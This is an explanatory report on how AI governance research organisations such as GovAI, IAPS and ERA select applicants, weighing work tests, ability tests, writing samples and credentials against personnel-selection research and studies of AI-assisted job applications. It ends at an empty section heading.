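# Writing samples, work tests and credentials in hiring for AI governance research

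## What do AI governance organisations ask applicants to submit, and how much do degrees count?

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage the development and use of artificial intelligence. Its researchers trained in computer science, political science, economics, law, philosophy or history, and some came from jobs in government or industry. No single degree leads into the work, so hiring organisations have to decide what they will accept as evidence that an applicant can do it.

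An employer can look at credentials, meaning degrees, the names of institutions and past job titles, or at something the candidate has produced. A written application is the set of answers a candidate submits in the first round, sometimes with a CV. A writing sample is a piece the candidate wrote earlier for another purpose. A work test is a task resembling the job, which the employer sets and grades. Some employers add an abstract reasoning assessment, a short automated test of general problem-solving that needs no subject knowledge.

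There is little public information on how AI governance organisations hire, and most of it consists of job adverts. These are good evidence of the steps an employer plans to take, but much weaker evidence of how graders weigh a well-argued answer against a doctorate.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) has published a fairly long run of such adverts. It began at Yale University in 2016 and is now an independent think tank with offices in London and Washington, according to GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, an advert from September 2026. GovAI offers three main research roles. Seasonal fellows spend three months on a project of their choice under a supervisor. Research Scholars hold a one-year visiting post, which they can spend on research or on applied work such as advising policymakers or starting an organisation. Research Fellows are experienced researchers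 on two-year renewable contracts, who also supervise junior colleagues. (The titles are easy to confuse: a seasonal fellow is a visitor for twelve weeks, a Research Fellow a longer-term member of staff.)

### The Research Scholar process in 2026

GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026), an advert posted on 21 July, lists four stages: a written application, an abstract reasoning assessment, one or two paid remote work tests, and two interviews with reference checks. GovAI accepted applications until 16 August. Candidates for Research Scholar and Research Fellow posts use the same application.

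Most of what GovAI asks for in the written application is not public. According to the advert, candidates need some familiarity with AI governance, expertise in a relevant domain, a demonstrated ability to produce excellent work or achieve impressive results, and a compelling explanation of how the post will help them have a large impact. But the adverts for Scholars and Research Fellows in 2025 and 2026 do not show whether GovAI asks for a writing sample. This may be because GovAI lists the required materials on the form instead, as it did on the first page of the form for its *Summer Fellowship 2024*. For two non-research posts in 2026, the *Hiring Specialist* and the *Hiring Associate*, GovAI asked for a CV or a link to a LinkedIn page or personal website, plus answers to a few short questions. The research form may be similar, but this is a guess.

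The Scholar advert has no detail on the abstract reasoning assessment either. GovAI is more specific about its fellowships. In the round for its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, everyone submits a written application, and only the candidates GovAI selects from these take an automated reasoning assessment of about 20 minutes, which comes before the work test.

The work test is remote, and GovAI pays candidates to take it. Some workstreams (GovAI's term for its lines of research) require a second test. The Scholar advert does not describe the task, the fee or the time allowed. Among GovAI's research adverts, only *DC Fellowship 2025/26* gives a length, describing the test as "brief (<30 minute)". That fellowship was for three months, and the test for a year-long salaried post may not be as short.

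Candidates on the Research Fellow track may also have to write a detailed research agenda for their first two years at GovAI. The 2026 version of GovAI's *Research Fellow* says that candidates who reach the work-test stage "will" have to produce one, while the 2025 version and the Scholar advert say they "may". The

 criteria also changed. In 2025 a successful Research Fellow needed a compelling explanation of how the role would help them have a large impact, whereas the corresponding line in 2026 asks for a compelling research proposal with a well-reasoned path to impact. GovAI therefore now puts more weight on a research plan when hiring experienced researchers.

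### When the reasoning assessment arrived

The abstract reasoning assessment is a recent addition. Candidates for GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025*, which held its work tests in January 2025, went from a written submission to a work test to an interview. The Washington fellowship round that spring had the same three steps. The rounds for Research Fellows and for GovAI's *Research Scholar* role, both with a deadline of 20 July 2025, followed broadly the same steps.

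The exception that summer was GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, which had an automated assessment of roughly 20 minutes before the work tests planned for August 2025. The advert does not specify what the assessment measured. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, which closed on 1 March 2026, listed an "abstract reasoning assessment", and by July 2026 so did the Scholar advert, which is for longer research posts. None of these adverts gives a reason for introducing the assessments.

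GovAI doesn't use it for every job either. Its September 2026 advert for a *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, who would coach fellows and grade their applications, lists a paid work test immediately after the written application.

The Washington advert for summer 2026 mentions four stages but lists only three, none of which is a work test. This could be a mistake, or that round may have been different. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, which closed to applications in July 2026, does list a paid work test.

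### How many people apply

GovAI's *Talent Systems Specialist*, an advert with a deadline of 3 November 2024, reported that fellowship applications per cohort had grown from 300 to 1,500 in the previous year. GovAI also wanted the new hire to help deal with AI-assisted applications. By August 2025, in *Hiring Manager*, GovAI was writing of "(tens of) thousands" of fellowship applications and describing its capacity to vet them as constrained. In September 2026 it put the total at nearly 20,000 a year for around 100 places.

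The August 2025 version of GovAI's recruitment page *Hiring Specialist* asks how a recruiter could pick the best 30 people out of 15,000 applications without overlooking somebody suitable. The 2026 version and GovAI's *Hiring Associate* repeat the question. The 15,000 figure illustrates the kind of problem the job involves and is not a count from a particular round. It is also hard to reconcile with the annual total of 20,000 applications, which would average about 5,000 for each of GovAI's four yearly fellowship cohorts (two in London and two in Washington).

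GovAI accepts very few applicants, but its published acceptance rates are also inconsistent with its stated total of applications. It gives a rate of 0.5% in its advert for London, where cohorts have 40 to 50 people, and 0.2% for Washington, where they have about 20. Those rates imply 16,000 to 20,000 applications a year in London and another 20,000 in Washington, nearly double the stated total. Perhaps many people apply in both cities and GovAI counts them once, or perhaps the rates come from different rounds.

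The number of applications limits how much GovAI can look at. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 20,000 applications, it would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two people working full time for a year. If GovAI sent work tests to ten candidates for every fellowship place (a made-up ratio, and probably a generous one), 95% of applicants would never receive one. For nearly everyone who applies, the selection process consists only of the written application, with or without a 20-minute abstract reasoning test. If degrees influence the outcome, they can do so most at this stage.

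### What GovAI says about degrees

GovAI states in its Research Scholar advert that there are "no educational requirements for this role". It adds that the most promising candidates typically have graduate degrees or relevant professional experience, but that it considers people at all career stages and has hired talented scholars with less experience. The 2025 advert included both statements in the same words.

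The two statements are compatible, because one is a rule about who may apply and the other is an observation about who tends to do well. GovAI describes a graduate degree as one common background among strong candidates, and a career in a relevant field as another.

Still, the observation could be true for two reasons. Graders may give credit for a master's degree on a CV, or they may give it no credit and people with graduate training may write better answers because they have had years of practice at something similar. The difference matters to applicants without a graduate degree, because a superb application would fully make up for the gap only if graders give the degree itself no credit. Applicants cannot tell from the adverts which explanation is right, because the adverts include no information on whether graders see a candidate's name and education while scoring the answers, or on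 what share of past Scholars lacked a graduate degree.

GovAI expects more of applicants for senior posts, mainly in experience. It sets "no strict educational requirements" for Research Fellows, but expects the most promising candidates to have several years of relevant research or policy experience and a track record of high-quality work. The more junior Washington fellowship has no specific requirements. GovAI says it welcomes promising undergraduates, but is "especially excited" about applicants with professional experience, research experience or graduate study. For the London fellowship, the first criterion GovAI lists is quality of work, meaning research that is clearly written, insightful and even-handed. GovAI adds that it is particularly keen on strong reasoning and clear, concise writing.

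Despite the lack of a degree requirement, GovAI says its past London cohorts have included senior government officials, senior academics, lawyers, software engineers and a Nobel Peace Prize nominee. Personal connections also play some part. Before the 2026 Scholar round opened, GovAI's *Research Scholar* invited readers to recommend people they knew, and called recommendations from its network "one of our best routes to strong candidates". GovAI promised to contact those people and encourage them to apply. Nothing on the page suggests that they skip a stage, but capable people whom nobody in the network knows miss out on that encouragement.

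### Other organisations in the field

Michael Aird, who worked on AI governance at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has described a policy that goes further than GovAI's. Aird said the team hired almost entirely on performance in work tests and interviews, rather than on credentials or experience, and sometimes took on undergraduates or people who had just graduated. Aird was describing only one team and gave no figures. Aird also said that experience often helps people do well in the work tests and interviews. This is relevant to GovAI's remark about graduate degrees, because an employer could ignore the education section of every CV and still hire mostly people with graduate training.

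In November 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had no open positions, and its careers page did not describe how it selects people. Its fellowship advert from early 2024 gave more detail. For ten places on a three-month programme, IAPS asked applicants to spend no more than two hours answering a set of prompts. It said it would assess them primarily on those answers, with names removed. This is blind grading, in which the marker doesn't see who wrote the work or where they studied. IAPS told candidates not to send a cover letter or photograph, and said that, for fairness, staff involved in hiring would decline requests to meet applicants.

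The 2024 advert did not ask for a degree. IAPS wanted some relevant knowledge of the candidate's chosen area, such as semiconductor supply chains, the Chinese government or the workings of US agencies. It opened the fellowship to people with any level of experience but, much like GovAI, expected early- or mid-career professionals with some work experience to fit best. Unlike GovAI's adverts, the IAPS advert explicitly promised anonymity, which removes at least one way a famous university could lift a mediocre answer. The word "primarily" leaves some room for other considerations.

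ERA, which runs a research fellowship in Cambridge, also starts with writing. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the first stage of its Winter 2027 round consisted mainly of short essay questions, answered at home, that should take about two hours. ERA planned to invite roughly the top 20% of candidates to an interview, so it would reject about four in five applicants based mainly on these essays. It would then hold a shorter second interview and contact referees for the candidates it liked most. The steps it describes do not include a work test.

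## Do work tests predict performance better than credentials?

A degree is indirect evidence of research ability. It shows that a university judged someone's work good enough, but the employer hasn't seen that work. With a work test, the employer sees a small amount of the job being done. Psychologists who study hiring distinguish samples of the work from signs that stand in for it, such as an intelligence score, and a degree is a sign in this sense. The argument for samples is that inferring job performance from them takes a smaller leap. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) makes this point in comparing work samples with paper-and-pencil tests.

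The second argument is about fairness. If graders mark a test blind, someone from an unknown university can compete with someone from Oxford.

*Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (Hunt, 2021) is an interview with the recruiting manager of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI. Hunt described work tests as the centre of the hiring process. After some basic screening, and before any interview, candidates took at least one paid test. Staff graded it blind and generally advanced only people who met a standard set beforehand. Early tests checked baseline skills such as writing, and later ones were more open-ended to leave room for judgement and creativity. Hunt had mostly stopped asking for cover letters, partly because their varied formats made them hard to anonymise.

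Hunt also said that impressive résumés were surprisingly bad at predicting work test scores. The interview includes no data on how people performed once hired, so when résumés and tests disagree, either could be the better guide to job performance. Also, if the basic screening removed the weakest résumés, the remaining ones would differ less from each other and would predict less.

### How well each method predicts performance

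The usual measure of a selection method is its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores on it and their later job performance, typically as rated by a supervisor. A validity of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

Researchers usually adjust the raw correlation in two ways. The first corrects for noise in supervisors' ratings, which makes any hiring method look less predictive than it is. Researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.60, a common estimate, this raises the correlation by about 29%.

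The other adjustment is for range restriction. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired, and their scores may all be similar. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.33 among applicants and an employer hires the top 2% on that test alone. Among those hired, the correlation between test score and performance would be about 0.12. Researchers therefore adjust the observed correlation upwards to estimate the validity among all applicants.

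*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) was the standard summary for two decades. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that the field had been adjusting far too much for range restriction. The same researchers set out the practical implications a year later. In the table, a structured interview is one with questions and scoring fixed in advance, and a general mental ability test is roughly an intelligence test. GovAI's abstract reasoning assessment is probably a short general mental ability test.

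| Method | Validity in Schmidt and Hunter | Validity in Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | not listed |

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers had mistakenly applied the same large adjustment for range restriction to two kinds of study. The adjustment came from studies that test applicants and follow them up, where restriction can be severe. But about 80% of studies test people who already have the job, and whom the employer usually chose by some other method. Restriction in these studies is usually small.

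Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can matter among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but only if the original hiring method correlated very strongly with the one under study (above about 0.70) and the employer hired 10% of applicants or fewer. They think it implausible that the average study met both conditions. I find no reason in the exchange to go back to the old numbers, though GovAI would easily meet the condition about hiring rates.

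Overadjustment for range restriction cannot explain why the figure for work tests fell, because Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to adjust their 0.54 for it. That figure came from a 1984 review that left no list of the studies it used. Roth and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, re-examined the older literature and found several faults. An influential early review had counted written tests of job knowledge as work tests. Some studies had compared only the best and worst thirds of workers, which inflates a correlation. In others, the person rating job performance already knew the test scores or had given the test. Six correlations with this last fault averaged 0.69. When Roth and colleagues pooled only studies without these faults, the average correlation was 0.26, or 0.33 after adjusting for noisy ratings.

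That fault would be hard to avoid in a small research organisation. If the person who graded a candidate's work test later supervises them, the supervisor's opinion is not an independent check on the test.

### How weak are credentials?

The figure of 0.10 for education is for years of schooling among people who applied for the same job. Schmidt and Hunter stress that education still has a large effect on which jobs people can get. Their example is a semi-skilled manual job whose applicants have between 9 and 12 years of schooling. Comparing those applicants is quite different from comparing someone who has a doctorate in international relations with someone who has a bachelor's degree in physics.

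Newer research finds education more predictive, at least when it is measured by how well people did rather than how long they studied. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2024), in *Making the grade?*, pooled 114 estimates and found an average validity of 0.21 for academic performance. Performance in courses in the student's major, or in courses that assessed behaviour relevant to the future job, had validities in the 0.30s and 0.40s, about as high as work tests. Professors' ratings predicted performance better than grades did. So an employer who ignores transcripts and academic references may be discarding useful evidence, particularly if the candidate's thesis was on a topic close to the job.

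Work experience is a weaker predictor of performance. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, found a validity of 0.06, and only 0.07 for experience relevant to the new position. Experience was somewhat more predictive when people had just started a job, but this result rests on few studies.

None of these estimates covers the prestige of a university or former employer, which is often what people mean when they complain about credentials. The case against counting prestige is mostly extrapolated from the good evidence against counting years.

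### What a validity of 0.33 is worth

Suppose an organisation chooses 30 people from 1,500 applicants, roughly the number GovAI reported for a fellowship cohort in 2024. It ranks everyone on a single score and takes the top 2%. If scores follow a normal distribution, those 30 people average about 2.42 standard deviations above the mean on that score. Their expected performance is the validity multiplied by 2.42:

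- Work test: 0.33 × 2.42 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations above the average applicant
- Years of experience: 0.07 × 2.42 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

If performance is also normally distributed, the first figure is at about the 79th percentile of applicants and the second at about the 57th, which is a big difference for an employer.

A work test can greatly improve the average hire and still miss nine in ten of the best applicants. By the same arithmetic, if the test has a validity of 0.33, the 30 people chosen include only about three of the 30 who would have performed best. Choosing by years of experience would find about one of them, and a lottery would find 0.6 on average.

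The example assumes that performance rises linearly with scores, that everyone offered a job accepts, and that 0.33 is the right validity for this job. It also assumes that all 1,500 people take the work test, which is unrealistic. If a written application first cuts the pool to 300, the 30 chosen from that shortlist score an average of 1.75 standard deviations above the shortlist's mean, and their expected performance is 0.58 standard deviations above the shortlist's average. This assumes the validity is still 0.33 within the shortlist, where it may be lower. The shortlist's quality depends on how well the written application predicts performance, and none of the validities above are for written applications.

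Structured interviews predict performance better than work tests on average, so the figures don't support calling work tests the best method available. But interviewing 1,500 people is impractical. The results for interviews also vary more between studies. Sackett and colleagues give a range of 0.18 to 0.66 for the middle 80% of interview validities, whereas the range for work tests is about 0.21 to 0.45. A cautious employer might reasonably prefer the work test.

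### Two hiring rounds for research analysts

The closest evidence from jobs like AI governance research comes from Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of generalist research analysts, which Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes in detail. Candidates went through a résumé screen, three remote work tests and an interview. Twelve people then did a three-month trial in person. Open Philanthropy hired four of them, and hired a fifth person without a trial because their work tests were outstanding.

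Even after three work tests and an interview, the assessors usually didn't feel they could judge a candidate's fit well until about two months into the trial. Muehlhauser attributed this partly to the difficulty of designing tests and partly to the work itself. Open Philanthropy had never done much of that work before, so it had no past examples of what a good result looked like.

This is a reason not to expect too much from a work test of a few hours, but it doesn't show that the tests failed. The people given trials had already done well on the tests, so their scores probably differed little, and even a good test is least useful for ranking people whose scores are close. The tests may have been much more useful for screening out weaker candidates earlier.

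Muehlhauser also described a trade-off between relevance and fairness. Open Philanthropy adapted some tests from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had refined them over years. These adapted tests seemed fairer and more reliably informative, but less like the job. A new test, which simulated evaluating a grant, was somewhat informative about fit but may have given an unfair advantage to people who already knew particular ideas.

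Of the 58 applicants who did best on the work tests, 90% had found the advert through multiple sources in Open Philanthropy's existing networks. None came from cold outreach. The tests may have favoured insiders, or the networks may have contained most of the strong candidates. Muehlhauser does not give the share of all applicants who came through the networks, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Either way, blind grading can help outsiders only if they apply, and Muehlhauser thought about a quarter of the 58 might not have applied without personal encouragement.

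The Effective Altruism Foundation, a small nonprofit with an office in Berlin, calculated correlations between the stages of a hiring round. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.) Sixty-six people applied for a research post and an operations post. They submitted a CV and a long application form and took a general mental ability test. Those who advanced took work tests, which staff marked blind. Staff felt that they learned a lot from the work tests that they had not learned from the first stage, and that the interviews added little.

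The correlations are almost worthless as evidence because the samples were so small. Ability scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the combined scores on everything else for the six research candidates, and 0.79 for the four operations candidates. A 95% confidence interval for the research figure runs from about −0.73 to 0.87. The foundation also had no measure of how well candidates later performed in the job.

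Larger rounds would help with the sample size, but employers still wouldn't learn how good the rejected candidates were. A commenter raised this problem on *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, a post by a hiring manager with over ten years' experience in effective altruism organisations. Another commenter suggested letting a small random share of rejected candidates through to the next stage to see how they do. This seems to require little extra work for an organisation with thousands of applicants, and it would directly test whether the first round is discarding good people. A third commenter thought employers could learn something by watching what rejected candidates achieve elsewhere.

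### Do the figures apply to research?

Most of the evidence on work tests comes from ordinary jobs. Schmidt and Hunter mention welders, machinists and carpenters, and give the example of an applicant repairing a series of electric motors. Repairing a motor takes an afternoon, and it is easy to check whether the motor runs. A research project can take a year, and part of the skill is choosing a question worth answering, which a test with a set question doesn't measure.

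Roth and colleagues (2005) sorted jobs into five levels of complexity, with scientists in the highest, and found no clear trend in the validity of work tests across the levels. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is weak evidence about any particular kind of research. Only one of their correlations came from job applicants rather than existing staff, who have less reason to try hard on a test.

When choosing between work tests and credentials, though, the exact number matters less than which predicts performance better. Even at 0.21, the low end of its range, a work test predicts performance better than years of education or experience do. That ranking would reverse for research only if research were quite unlike other work. Relevant academic performance is closer to work tests as a predictor, and the evidence doesn't settle which is better.

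Sackett and colleagues note that work tests generally don't suit jobs in which people learn the skills after they are hired. That makes the tests harder to use for entry-level posts such as a three-month fellowship, which is partly training. A work test may also pick out people with more experience but not necessarily more aptitude, a concern the National Academies volume traces to a 1974 review. If so, graduate training would still give candidates an advantage even when graders ignore degrees.

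One reply is that an employer can supply the background material and test what the candidate does with it. Most applicants to a research fellowship have read difficult texts and written arguments, even if they've never written about AI policy. But a test that depends less on knowledge of the field also resembles the job less, and that resemblance was the reason for using it. Another reply is that work tests are more open to newcomers than a degree that takes years to earn because, as Sackett and colleagues point out, people can improve at the tests through study and practice.

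### Group differences and ability tests

Blind grading prevents a grader from marking somebody down because of a name, but it can't remove differences between groups in the scores that an impartial grader would give. These differences are large in US data. A summary by Sackett and colleagues puts the average gap between White and Black candidates on work tests at 0.67 standard deviations, not far below the 0.79 for general mental ability tests. Roth, Bobko and colleagues (2008) had earlier noted, in *Work Sample Tests in Personnel Selection*, a general belief that ethnic differences on work tests were low or comparatively low.

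Gaps of this size matter most when an employer is very selective. Suppose scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and 10% of White candidates pass a cutoff. With a gap of 0.67, about 2.5% of Black candidates would pass. With the structured interview's gap of 0.23, about 6.5% would. Years of experience have a gap of 0.49 and almost no validity, so replacing work tests with that credential would lose most of the predictive power and keep much of the disparity.

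These figures may not carry over to London, or to other groups such as people writing in a second language. The 2018 Open Philanthropy round provides only weak evidence on this. About 40% of all applicants said they would need a US visa, compared with 30% of the 58 who did best on the work tests. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The case for ability tests has weakened more than the case for work tests. Sackett and colleagues report a newer analysis of 113 studies from this century, which puts the validity of ability tests at 0.23, down from an earlier estimate of 0.31. The analysis suggests that the older figure may reflect an economy with more manufacturing and less teamwork. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues examined combinations of six selection methods, which did not include work tests.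 They concluded that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity and substantially reduces the disadvantage to Black candidates.

A rough calculation suggests that an employer that already uses work tests would gain little by adding an ability test. Scores on the two kinds of test have a correlation of between 0.32 and 0.48, according to Roth and colleagues' 2005 analysis. With that overlap, adding an ability test to a work test with a validity of 0.33 would raise the combined validity by at most 0.06, and perhaps by only 0.01.

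The stronger argument for an ability test is that it is quick to deploy and a computer can mark it, whereas a person has to read each work test. Sackett and colleagues still see a place for ability tests in high-volume screening, and in jobs with long and expensive training, because ability has been a very strong predictor of how well people learn. GovAI's fellowships fit the first description well and the second to some extent. But they give the ability test before the work test, so a 20-minute puzzle can rule out a candidate who would have excelled at the work test.

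## Is good writing evidence of research ability, now that AI can write?

Before the interview, an AI governance organisation mostly sees a candidate's writing. One argument for judging candidates on it is that much of the job is writing too. Someone who has worked out how a government should regulate AI chips still has to explain it to officials. Sam Clarke's *Some talent needs in AI governance* summarises interviews with a small number of people hiring in the field. Its list of useful research skills, which the interviews informed but the interviewees didn't necessarily endorse, includes both writing and reasoning transparency (showing readers the thinking behind a conclusion). Clarke also reports high demand for people who can write "touchstone pieces" that explain and justify important ideas.

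Writing also lets a grader check an argument. If a candidate claims that a licensing rule would delay dangerous AI systems and explains why, the grader can look for any step that fails. This can reveal faults that better prose wouldn't fix. For example, a commenter on Clarke's post who had judged an AI policy contest said the most common fault was that entrants hadn't thought about the organisations that would have to follow their rules, including whether those organisations could comply at all.

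The same interviews also give a reason not to rely on writing. Some interviewees thought that weak writing was partly holding certain junior researchers back, and that writing is easier to get good at than reasoning. Clarke calls this anecdotal evidence and concludes that those researchers should work on their writing. But if the interviewees are right, an employer who marks down clumsy prose will also reject some people who reason well and could have learned to write on the job. The employer could also hire an editor to help them, which is far easier than hiring someone to do a researcher's thinking.

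Some of those people will be writing in a second language. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that native English speakers have long had a substantial advantage in scientific communication because most high-impact research is in English.

Prose and argument are different kinds of evidence, and the reasons for judging candidates on their writing are mostly reasons for judging their arguments. Even a careful grader who tries to ignore the grammar will probably give a fluent paragraph some credit for being easier to follow.

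### Writing samples and timed tests

With a writing sample, an employer can see months of research, including how the candidate treated inconvenient evidence, whether they reached a conclusion and what question they chose, which a set test leaves out. But the employer doesn't know who did what. A supervisor may have suggested the question, a co-author may have done the analysis and an editor may have rewritten the introduction.

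Samples are also hard to compare. One candidate sends a 40-page dissertation and another a two-page briefing, while a former civil servant may have nothing they are allowed to share. Blind grading is difficult too, because anyone can search for the title of a published paper and find the author.

A timed work test makes candidates comparable by giving everyone the same task and the same number of hours. But it also rewards speed, which matters less when a project takes a year, though how much less depends on the job. Clarke lists getting up to speed quickly among the skills useful for research generally, and says think-tank staff close to government need to be comfortable "sprinting", for example to produce a decision memo while a political opportunity lasts, so a tight deadline is a realistic part of the test for them.

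In an online discussion of hiring, one policy worker described interviews in which employers asked candidates to invent a policy and justify imposing it on everyone in the country. The worker objected that this tests the surface-level thinking policymakers should avoid, since an idea invented on the spot may have a technical flaw that makes it useless. Employers should instead let candidates present finished work, both in the written application and at the interview.

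This is a good objection to asking candidates to invent policy, but a weaker one to timed tests in general, because an employer can instead ask them to find the flaw in somebody else's proposal. An employer learns more from finished work if the candidate has to defend it in person. Someone who wrote a paper can usually say which alternatives they rejected and what they would now change. These conversations take staff time, so they only work for a shortlist.

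### What happened to written signals after ChatGPT

In economics, a costly signal is evidence of ability that is informative because less able people find it harder to produce. A carefully tailored job application used to be one. It took time and some understanding of the job, so weaker or less interested candidates tended not to write one.

Some of the best data come from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off jobs such as building a website. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely coders tailored their proposals to each job. Before language models, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread,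 employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the older market without any written signal. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Part of this effect comes from bidding, because abler workers tended to have higher costs and so lost out when employers had little except price to go on. A fellowship with a fixed stipend has no bidding, so that part wouldn't carry over. The simulation also depends on a model that estimates ability from bids and effort, assuming that abler workers find effort easier.

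Employers had little besides the proposals to judge ability by, and the same may be true in hiring for AI governance research. In the model, proposals had a correlation of 0.55 with ability. Reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.5 million applications on the same site around April 2023, when it launched a tool that drafts a proposal in one click. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between the application and the job post. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from the employer weakened by 51%, and the link with getting an offer by 79%. Yet applicants had used the tool for only 17% of applications. Employers couldn't see which ones, so people who had written their own probably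 lost some of the benefit too. (The tool may not deserve all the blame, as OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier.)

Employers also began to rely slightly more on reviews of past work, with the link between workers' reviews and hearing back from employers growing by 5%. The overall share of jobs filled didn't change, but Cui and colleagues warn that a shift towards reviews favours established workers over newcomers. In AI governance, the nearest equivalents to reviews are degrees, references and past employers. Kusumegi and colleagues similarly worry that journal editors may fall back on authors' pedigree and institutions. Credentials could therefore gain influence over hiring without predicting performance any better than before.

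Employers can't easily spot AI-written applications. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Signals*, gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a cover letter to one of four large companies. Only some of the students could use ChatGPT 3.5. Company recruiters, who didn't know about the experiment, rated the letters from the ChatGPT group about 0.22 standard deviations higher, and the weakest letters gained most. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters assessed some of the letters and did no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT.

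The students with ChatGPT were not detectably more likely to get an interview, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Recruiters cared most about clarity and the section on the applicant's motivation, and ChatGPT improved neither. It cut language errors by more than a third but made the letters harder to read by using longer words. I would not count on this result lasting, since newer models are much better at writing about a particular person who supplies the details.

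Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the letters. It consistently gave higher scores to those it had helped write, without being told which they were. If an organisation with thousands of applications used AI for the first round of marking, it would risk favouring candidates who had used a similar model.

### Complex prose in research papers

Cover letters are very different from research papers. The closest evidence on research writing comes from Kusumegi and colleagues, who collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large repositories. They estimated from the wording of abstracts which authors had used AI, and measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. They then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

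More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference, so it isn't just a result of some papers having had less time to get published.

The study shows that long sentences and long words, which readers associated with good research, became a bad sign in AI-assisted papers within about a year and a half of ChatGPT's release. It doesn't show that clear writing has stopped being informative, because long sentences and long words are close to the opposite of the clear, concise writing that GovAI asks for. The study also doesn't establish causation, since researchers with weaker results may have been more inclined to use AI. Its detection method almost certainly misses people who edited AI text heavily,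 and it ends before the more advanced reasoning models arrived.

### When AI makes a signal more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that AI can also make applications more informative. In their model, the quality of an application is the sum of the candidate's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI and random noise. Everyone chooses the same effort in equilibrium, so the correlation between quality and expertise is

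$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_{ng}}{\sigma_n\sqrt{\sigma_n^2+\sigma_g^2+2\sigma_{ng}+\sigma_\epsilon^2}}$$

where $\sigma_n^2$, $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ are the variances of expertise, the AI boost and noise. The important term is $\sigma_{ng}$, the covariance between expertise and the boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI than non-experts do.

Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Without AI, the correlation is 0.71. Now let candidates use AI, and suppose the boost has a variance of 2:

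- If the boost has nothing to do with expertise, the correlation falls to 0.50.
- If non-experts gain more (a covariance of −0.5), it falls to 0.29.
- If experts gain more (a covariance of 1), it rises to 0.82.

AI makes writing samples weaker evidence of research ability when it helps some applicants more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, or when it mainly helps applicants who lack expertise. If it improved everyone's writing by exactly the same amount, employers could adjust for it and the samples would be as informative as before.

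In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues tested the model by having 343 people write pitches for jobs or business ideas. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Then 801 evaluators, who knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT, estimated how likely each writer was to have relevant experience. ChatGPT increased their errors by a modest 4–9%, depending on the measure, though the increase in squared error without taking logs was too small to detect.

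The results differed for writers from non-English-speaking countries. Among them, experts gained more from ChatGPT than non-experts, and on one of the two main measures evaluators judged their expertise more accurately with ChatGPT than without. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that specialists know the English terms of their own field, which helps them steer ChatGPT. This is encouraging, because AI may remove a language barrier that hides expertise. But on the other measure, the difference between English-speaking and non-English-speaking countries was not significant. The quality ratings of these writers' pitches also rose less than those of other writers, contrary to the prediction of the paper's model.

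Employers may also learn something from how applicants use AI. Cui and colleagues found that workers on Freelancer.com submitted more than three quarters of AI drafts within a minute, and that those who had written more tailored applications before the AI tool was introduced spent longer editing. An extra 3.5 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.31 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.6%. But people may take more trouble over jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the offers.

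### Remote work tests in late 2026

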